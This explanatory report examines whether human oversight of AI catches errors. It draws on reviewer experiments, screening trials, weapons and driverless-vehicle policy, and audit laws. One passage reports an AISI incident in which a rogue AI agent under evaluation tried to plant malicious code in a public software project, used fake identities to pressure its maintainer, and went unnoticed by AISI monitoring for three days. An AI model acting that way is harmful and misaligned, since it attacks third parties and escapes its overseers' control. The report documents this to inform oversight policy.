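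The discriminatory advice still changed the outcome. Without AI, the participants tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. A small bias repeated over thousands of choices can change who gets hired, even if people ignore most of the advice. The participants' own preferences also influenced their choices as much with AI as without it, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

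The way participants were paid weakens that conclusion somewhat. They earned money for picking good performers, not for treating applicants fairly, so they had little reason to reject discriminatory advice that helped them. But many employers set similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which they needed at least as much as they needed to pay attention.

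### What hundreds of experiments show

Any single experiment may be unusual, so researchers have also pooled results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people working with AI against people alone, and against either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

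Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, an AI classified pictures of birds correctly 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. The AI was also right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, but people managed only 55%, and together they reached 69%, worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. The hotel review result fits Bainbridge's doubts about asking operators to check a computer that outperforms them.

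*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an October 2026 successor by the same three researchers, covers generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step, so extraction errors could remain.

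By contrast, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which was right 71% of the time. The paper attributes this to a skill that includes getting useful answers from the AI, checking for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people may add less to a model that makes fewer mistakes.

These averages measure overall performance, not the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. If a reviewer wrongly overruled an AI on ten trivial cases and stopped one fatal mistake, the two together would score worse than the AI alone, but most people would still want the reviewer. Most of the experiments can't show whether this happens, because they count every error equally or measure something else, such as speed.

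### Where people add something

Breast screening provides the strongest field evidence that people and AI can work well together. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains. About 90% of scans went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

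Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of such trials, adds that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that false positives did not rise significantly. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include some that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. HealthDay (2026) reports this result as non-inferior, meaning that screening with AI was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

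In Germany, a study of 463,094 women in routine screening found a similar gain. Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while the share of women called back for more tests stayed about the same.

These results show that AI helps radiologists, but not how much radiologists help the AI, because neither study tested the AI deciding alone. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to measuring this. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers, while AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The radiologist added about 6% to what the AI found by itself. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true gain could be smaller. Still, relative to what the AI caught alone, the estimated gain is much larger than the 0.6 percentage points in Anthropic's experiment.

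Reading mammograms is also repetitive, and nearly all the scans are normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week. Boredom alone therefore can't explain why the testers did so badly. The radiologists are specialists looking for one kind of problem, with the evidence in front of them. Screening programmes also have procedures for difficult cases, such as a second independent reading or a consensus meeting. A programmer who gets a permission request in the middle of other work has none of these advantages.

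Human review also stopped a harmful action by an AI agent outside experiments on reviewers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring agents' hacking ability when some of them began to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one agent that tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that this person refused after a warning from a student who had examined the code.

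The reviewer had advantages that Anthropic's testers lacked: the project was the reviewer's own, the request came from a stranger, and someone else had looked at the code and objected. But one success doesn't establish a catch rate, because nobody knows how many similar attempts reviewers elsewhere have approved. AISI says that in several cases the margin was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier.

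AISI's own supervision was slower. The agents' activity began on 25 July, but nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran, and staff discovered the activity only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They then stopped all the runs within an hour.

### What raises or lowers the catch rate

Expert reviewers catch more AI errors, but bad advice can still mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

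| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with right suggestions | Rated correctly with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct, so an employer who watched these radiologists only at those times could not have told the strong reviewers from the weak ones. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The effect also occurs outside X-rays. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

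Reviewers catch fewer errors when they have reason to trust the AI. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions, and the physicians in the heart-sound trial had heard that their system was 96% accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 study of recruiters, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves, so a somewhat worse AI can sometimes produce better overall results. A catch rate measured with an old model may therefore overstate the share of errors reviewers will catch with a more accurate replacement.

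According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify independently, and trainees and non-specialists accept more wrong outputs than specialists do. These findings support part of Relins and Birks' argument about police summaries.

The number of requests probably matters too, given how far refusals fell during a session in Anthropic's experiment. The company's users also reject plans far more often than single prompts, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

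Rules on oversight often rely on training and explanations, which have a poor record. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate when a language model gave them wrong recommendations. The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but their 2026 analysis associates explanations with a larger improvement over people working alone. Green and the medical education review both raise the concern that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers.

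Dividing the work looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole task. The researchers call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The finding fits the screening results, where the AI selects which scans need a second radiologist.

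A high catch rate is also not enough if the reviewer rejects good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. On their own, they missed about a fifth of the severe cases. Their error rate improved only slightly when they had help from an AI that had correctly flagged every severe case, and most of the remaining mistakes were in a type of case that is hard to recognise. A general warning about automation bias would have helped the radiologists who were shown planted errors, because they trusted the AI too much, but it would not have helped these cardiologists, who trusted it too little.

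## Why has the disagreement not been settled?

Better experiments would settle only part of the disagreement about human oversight. Researchers can measure how many errors a reviewer catches, but the parties also use the same phrase for different arrangements and want oversight for different purposes. They face different consequences when something goes wrong, and they compare oversight with different alternatives. The systems also change faster than researchers can study them or legislatures can regulate them. All five causes contribute to disputes over autonomous weapons, driverless vehicles and AI in medicine.

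### One phrase for different arrangements

In June 2024 Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, described a case in which people could oversee driverless cars but could not intervene to prevent a crash. *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop, records her view that "human in the loop" needs a better definition. The company running those cars could truthfully say that people oversaw them, even though a critic would be right that nobody had control.

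The confusion also makes existing evidence harder to use. Anthropic's experiment tested people who approved individual commands. It did not test supervisors who watch totals or managers who set limits, but someone who cites it against "the human in the loop" in general may be criticising those roles too.

Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean, which more studies can't settle. The parties could resolve much of it by stating what the person overseeing an AI system sees, what that person can change, and what happens if that person does nothing. Some parties may prefer not to, because a vague phrase lets governments or companies with conflicting aims sign the same text, and precise wording would force them to argue about those aims.

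### Different purposes

Suppose an experiment showed that officials who review benefit refusals catch only 5% of the wrong ones. People who want the review to catch errors would have good reason to replace it with something better. Those who think a claimant deserves a hearing from another person might keep the review and make it longer, while a minister who wants a named official to answer for each refusal might leave it unchanged.

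Evidence can show how well an arrangement serves each purpose, but not which purpose should take priority. Some people object to a machine deciding whom to kill even if it would kill fewer civilians than a soldier would, so a study of its accuracy would not address their objection.

Still, evidence can make the parties more honest about their purposes. If an agency claims that its reviewers protect people from errors, but a test shows that the reviewers catch almost none, the agency has to improve the review or defend it on other grounds.

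### Different costs and liabilities

A company that sells AI agents benefits when customers let the agents work without interruption. The customer pays for human reviewers, and the person harmed by an error may never have chosen the system. At the National Academies' workshop, Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society, a research institute, similarly linked risk to power, because power can determine how much risk is acceptable and who bears it.

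Liability can also make people want oversight for reasons unrelated to whether it works. An employer may want an employee to sign every decision because that moves some of the blame to the employee. An official whose managers punish wrong payments but ignore slow ones has a reason to refuse doubtful claims, even when the system correctly recommends paying them.

Better records would help with disputes about what happened when a system failed. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues propose that highly automated systems keep an audit trail, much as aircraft carry flight recorders, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure and assign accountability. They add that a recorder is not enough, because people must also interview witnesses, collect physical evidence and interpret it all. For social robots and similar systems, they found no standard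 recorder and no established process for investigating accidents.

These records could show that an operator had three seconds to react, but not how to divide the blame between the operator and the company that designed the job that way. More evidence would therefore remove only part of this cause of the disagreement. Legislatures and courts can do more, because they can change who pays for harm. A developer that had to compensate everyone its agent harmed would care more about whether the customer's reviewers could do their job.

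### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who moderated the panel at which Cummings and Nguyen spoke, has given the best-known account of how blame can fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if the operator had little control over it. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

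One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly manually with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but attributing the crash to pilot error overlooks the design that gave them control at the worst moment and the years of automated flight that left them with little practice at flying this way. Elish is concerned with who is blamed after an accident, while Green similarly criticizes oversight rules for shifting responsibility away from the leaders who chose the system.

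The usual reply is that naming a responsible person makes that person check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. The experiment supports the reply, but its participants could check the aid against other instruments, so accountability gave them a reason to use information they already had.

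A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 supports both arguments. An Uber test car with one safety driver on board hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

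The driver had more control than Elish assumes, because she could have braked. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for watching her phone. But Uber had given one person the job of staying alert in a car that rarely needed her to intervene, and only she received a criminal penalty. The threat of blame had not kept her attention on the road.

Elish's argument and the reply can both be right if accountability makes operators try harder but does not help those who lack time, information or authority. Researchers could test this by making some reviewers personally responsible and giving others more time, then comparing how many errors each group catches. The experiment would not settle the moral question of whether it is fair to punish someone for failing at a task that most people would fail at.

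### Different baselines

In the pooled experiments, people working with AI usually did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Two parties can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, an AI system 90, and the two together 86. One party can point out that the pair did better than the doctor alone, and the other that it did worse than the AI alone.

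| Compared with | Result for the doctor and AI together | What someone might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor alone | Six more correct diagnoses | The hospital should adopt the AI |
| The AI alone | Four fewer correct diagnoses | The doctor's review makes things worse |
| A perfect system | Fourteen wrong diagnoses | Neither arrangement is safe enough |

All three comparisons are accurate, and which is most useful depends on the decision. A hospital that cannot legally let the AI diagnose alone should compare doctors using the AI with doctors working without it. A regulator deciding whether to let the AI diagnose alone needs to know how it performs by itself. Perfection is a poor test of whether to adopt a system, since the existing arrangement would fail it too, but the 14 errors show where to look for improvements.

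Evidence could do more to remove this cause of the disagreement than the others. Many experiments never test the AI alone, and researchers could easily add that comparison. Some disagreement would remain about which errors matter most, because error totals count fatal and trivial mistakes equally.

### Systems that change faster than studies and laws

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Act's human oversight rules for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027. Research is also slow. By the time researchers have recruited participants, run an experiment and published the results, many users have moved to a newer model.

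People may check a more accurate model less, so the rate at which they caught an older model's errors may be too high for a newer one. David Bates of Harvard University raised this concern at the National Academies' workshop. Delay also lets each side dismiss results it dislikes by saying that they concern an obsolete system.

One-off studies go out of date when AI systems change, so doing more of them would not settle the disagreement. Organisations would have to repeat the same test after each change, and laws would have to set a standard that still made sense for the next model. Even then, the results would only keep the factual part of the disagreement up to date.

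### Autonomous weapons

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons has relied for years on a phrase with no agreed meaning. The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012, and the revised version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses force. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for missing a chance to clarify the wording.

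Requiring an appropriate level of judgment does not mean that a person must approve each target. A commander who confirms every strike could say they had met this requirement, and so could one who chooses the area, the time and the type of target, then lets the weapon select what to attack. The first commander is in the loop, while the second is at most on the loop once the weapon is in the air.

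The categories of weapon are also unclear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, while the US categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An order could therefore change a weapon's category without changing the weapon. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, counts three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, so allies in the same operation could apply different ones.

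US senators have tried to make the rule more specific. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a framework under which operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The weapon must also give them adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that the annual defence bill does not explain what human judgment would look like when the military uses AI to plan attacks. The proposed features would allow operators to intervene, but they might still approve a bad target.

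The senators are also concerned with accountability. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. A commander can be responsible for an attack without approving the individual target, so a rule about responsibility does not specify when in the process a person must act.

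### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 these ambiguities became the subject of a contract dispute. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models to the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and engaging targets.

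Amodei (2026) gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The next day, in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*, Toropin and O'Brien (2026) reported the department's view, quoting its spokesman, Sean Parnell.

| Question | Anthropic | Defence department |
|---|---|---|
| Should today's AI power weapons with no human role? | No. It is not reliable enough, although such weapons may later prove critical to defence | It does not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement" |
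| Should the contract rule this out? | Yes | No. It wants the model for "all lawful purposes" |
| Who makes operational decisions? | The military | The military, and no company may "dictate the terms" |

Both sides' statements confirm that a company asked for more human control than its customer, a government department, would accept in a contract. The department denied wanting weapons with no human role, and the statements do not show that it planned to build them.

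Part of the disagreement may come from wording. A commander who launches a weapon is involved in its use, even if the weapon then selects and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic's clause would rule out using Claude in that weapon, but a standard of "human involvement" might not. The department could therefore have been sincere in its denial and still have wanted to keep an option that Anthropic would have ruled out.

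Anthropic's objection was partly about evidence. Amodei wrote that current AI could not match the critical judgment of trained troops. Better test results could in principle answer that part of the objection. He had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

The disagreement over who sets the limits would remain even if the weapon were perfectly reliable. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) accepted in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and described Anthropic's two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. The department evidently regarded such limits as interference in operations. Both wanted a human in command, but Anthropic wanted some of the limits written into the contract, and the department wanted to set all of them itself within the law.

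As a result, in March the department designated Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk under two different laws, a step it had never taken against an American company. Courts have since reached different conclusions. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The military can still stop buying Claude if it dislikes the restrictions (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

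On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It took seriously the defence secretary's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full court to review the decision.

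Anthropic had described the risk that an unreliable weapon might kill the wrong people, while the judges in the majority worried that a model might refuse an order and leave soldiers without a tool they depend on. Either failure could harm civilians and troops, but Anthropic would probably face more criticism for the first and the department for the second. Test data on both failures would help, though the parties might still disagree about which is worse.

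### New weapons rules and the UN talks

The president took the department's side on who controls the technology. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

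The memorandum preserves human oversight by keeping commanders accountable and requiring AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is close to having a human on the loop, but the human must work for the government. The policy treats a supplier's ability to switch a system off as a vulnerability, while Anthropic might see it as a safeguard.

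The White House also gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the weapons directive, and required a review every year after that. Annual reviews make sense for fast-changing technology, but the first deadline alarmed some in Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians if it shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. He also raised the possibility that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident, to turn a host country against American bases.

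Supporters of faster adoption compare new systems with those of rival militaries, while Gallego compares them with systems that have passed the existing tests. More testing would give both sides better information, but it takes time, and they disagree about how much would be lost by waiting. The department has gone ahead in the meantime. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new command that the defence secretary had proposed only two months earlier.

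International talks are much slower. In November 2026, UN talks on AI weapons in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weakened agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The countries left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

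The quotation in Stanciuc's headline helps explain why accuracy data would not end these talks. If the objection to a weapon is that nobody can hold it accountable, making the weapon more accurate does not resolve it. A government could resolve it by making a commander legally responsible for whatever the weapon does, but Elish's argument would then apply if the commander could not have predicted or stopped the attack.

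### Driverless cars and trucks

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has unusually good data in its favour. The company found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Yet on 11 November California barred the cars from its freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported the figures and the restriction that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets.

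The safety figures and the restriction are compatible. Waymo's comparison estimates how often its cars injure people relative to human drivers over all those miles. California was responding to a rare situation that most drivers would recognise at once from the line of police cars. A fleet can have a better overall record than human drivers and still handle such situations worse. A software fault can also affect many cars at once, whereas a driver's confusion usually affects only one car.

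More data could narrow this dispute a lot. Waymo and the state could compare crashes on freeways alone, and count how often cars mishandle closures, police instructions and emergency vehicles, including when nobody is hurt. They would still have to decide how many strange failures to tolerate in exchange for fewer ordinary injuries. Someone concerned mainly with the total number of injuries might keep the cars on the freeway while Waymo fixed the problem, but a regulator who would have to explain a crash in a closed lane might take them off until it was fixed.

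Nobody in a Waymo car has to watch the road. Remote staff can send guidance when a car signals for it, but they do not normally drive the car. California's restriction was a human decision about where the system could operate, so it counts as institutional oversight. It also protected road users without requiring anyone to notice a mistake in the seconds before a crash.

The fight over driverless trucks is about whether to keep a person in the cab. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, supported it on grounds of both safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that state regulators already had enough authority, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

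The operator would have been on the loop, watching a truck that drove itself. Bainbridge's evidence about how quickly attention fades suggests the operator might be a weak safeguard on a long, uneventful route. Researchers could test this by comparing crashes and near misses in trucks with and without an operator. If operators prevented few crashes, the safety case for the bill would weaken, but the argument for protecting drivers' incomes would be unaffected. If they prevented many, trucking companies would still lose much of the saving they hoped for, because they would have to pay an operator in every truck.

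Business partners can disagree about whether a self-driving truck needs a person in the cab. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, began running them without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat because PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, asked it to, citing prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said it did not need the observer to operate the truck safely. The two companies had different things to lose, since PACCAR had its reputation as a manufacturer at stake and Aurora was trying to prove that its software works.

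### A clinician's signature

A doctor who approves an AI recommendation will often be the easiest person to sue if it harms the patient. Under US malpractice law, liability generally depends on whether the doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done in the same situation. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this standard to cases where an AI system recommends something unusual.

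Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 mg and an AI recommends 20 mg for a particular patient. If the doctor follows the advice and the patient is harmed, the doctor may be liable for departing from standard care. A doctor who gives 10 mg is probably not liable, even if 20 mg would have worked better. The legally safest course for the doctor is therefore to use AI to confirm ordinary decisions and ignore it when it suggests something new, which is also when it might be most useful.

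This gives the doctor a strong reason to check, as the reply to Elish predicts, but the doctor may not be able to. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that a person can't sift through the thousands of data points behind some AI outputs to see whether the output is wrong. A doctor doesn't always need to, because someone who knows that a patient has failing kidneys can reject a dangerous dose without retracing the calculation. But if the system misread an old test result and the recommendation looks reasonable, the doctor may have no warning before signing. Blaming the doctor for that error would fit Elish's description well.

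Evidence can change who bears this liability. If good trials showed that patients did better when doctors followed a particular system, using it could become part of the standard of care, and a doctor who ignored it might then be at fault. Better records would also help courts assign liability. Falco and colleagues suggest that medical devices log every keypress and its time, along with sensor data on the device's state. A court could then see what the doctor entered and when, though it would still have to decide how much of the loss the hospital or the developer should bear.

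Professionals are uncertain about their liability. At the National Academies' workshop, Bates said that false statements by language models could lead to malpractice, and asked who should be held accountable. He favoured people working with AI over fully autonomous systems because he expected this to improve performance more. He also noted that patients could learn that AI played a part in their care but could not opt out of it. A patient who wants a person to make the decision may not be satisfied by proof that a person working with AI is accurate.

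### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval

In January 2026 Utah started a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, in which an AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes some riskier drugs, including controlled substances. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone. The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, warned that using AI without physicians' input poses serious risks.

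The pilot changes who is liable as well as who makes the decision. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI system, so an injured patient can make a claim without finding a doctor who approved the renewal. The arrangement avoids blaming a clinician who would have had a few seconds to review each request, but it also removes someone who might have noticed that the patient's condition had changed.

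Supporters and critics of such pilots tend to have different patients in mind. Without the AI, a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment may go untreated for several weeks, while a patient with a regular doctor would have the prescription reviewed by someone who knows their history. The state could compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits in both groups, and might find that automatic renewal helps the first and harms the second. It would then have to decide whether to offer the service to everyone, and whether patients who prefer a doctor should have to wait longer for one.

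## When does a human reviewer take a system outside the audit rules?

Many laws on automated decisions apply only when people play a small enough part in the decision. Under such a law, a company that adds a reviewer may no longer have to test its system, tell people about it or let them appeal. The dispute over what counts as real human involvement therefore affects which systems anyone checks. Twenty of the 41 policies in Green's survey restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but newer laws set different thresholds. New York City requires an independent audit of the hiring tools its law covers. The EU, California and Colorado rely more on assessments, notices, records and appeals, which still give an outsider something to examine.

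### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include explicit consent, but someone who consents can still ask for a person to intervene. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the right covers.

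The word "solely" seems to give companies an easy way to avoid the GDPR's protections. Clyde (2021) argued in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that a company could do so merely by setting up a human review department whose staff follow strict instructions and have little power. EU data protection authorities had already tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, which state that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

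In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exemption further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to.

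After SCHUFA, a company can't rely merely on having a person sign the refusal. But the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender counts as drawing "strongly" on it. The case also involved one company passing a score to another, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an employer that runs its own ranking tool.

### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts a system in one of the high-risk fields, such as recruitment, if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet one of four conditions:

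- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment "without proper human review".
- It performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment, such as translating documents.

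The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. A tool that ranks CVs by how well each applicant would do the job is profiling them, so its provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by telling customers to have a recruiter check the ranking.

If a system doesn't profile anyone, its provider decides whether the system qualifies for the exemption and must register it in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in its 2025 plan to simplify the Act. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust.

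Legislators kept the registration but shortened it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deletes two items from the list in the EU's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems* (2024): a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the member states where the provider offers it. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, document its reasoning and give that document to national authorities on request.

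A journalist or job applicant will therefore be able to see that a company claims its tool is for a "preparatory task", but not the company's reasons for that claim. An authority can ask for those reasons, but it first needs some cause to pick that entry out of the database, and the deleted summary could have provided one.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. If a tool shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's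 "impact ratio" is 0.75.

"Substantially assist" sounds broad, but the city's rules define it narrowly. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, a tool meets the definition if the employer does one of three things:

- relies exclusively on its output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a different conclusion, such as a recruiter's judgement

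Suppose an employer bases 30% of a candidate's score on the tool's ranking, 35% on experience and 35% on education. The ranking could easily decide who gets an interview, but the employer would not need an audit, even if its recruiter paid little attention, because the rule depends on the weight given to the output and not on the quality of anyone's review.

### California and Colorado

Two US states will apply new rules from 1 January 2027, and they treat the human reviewer very differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them. California's privacy regulations cover a tool only if a business uses it to "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that it makes a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

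- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

This test is much better than "solely", because a recruiter who merely accepts each recommendation fails the second part. Oddly, though, a California lender that hid the tool's output from its staff to prevent bias, as DWP does, would also fail, even if the staff judged every application independently.

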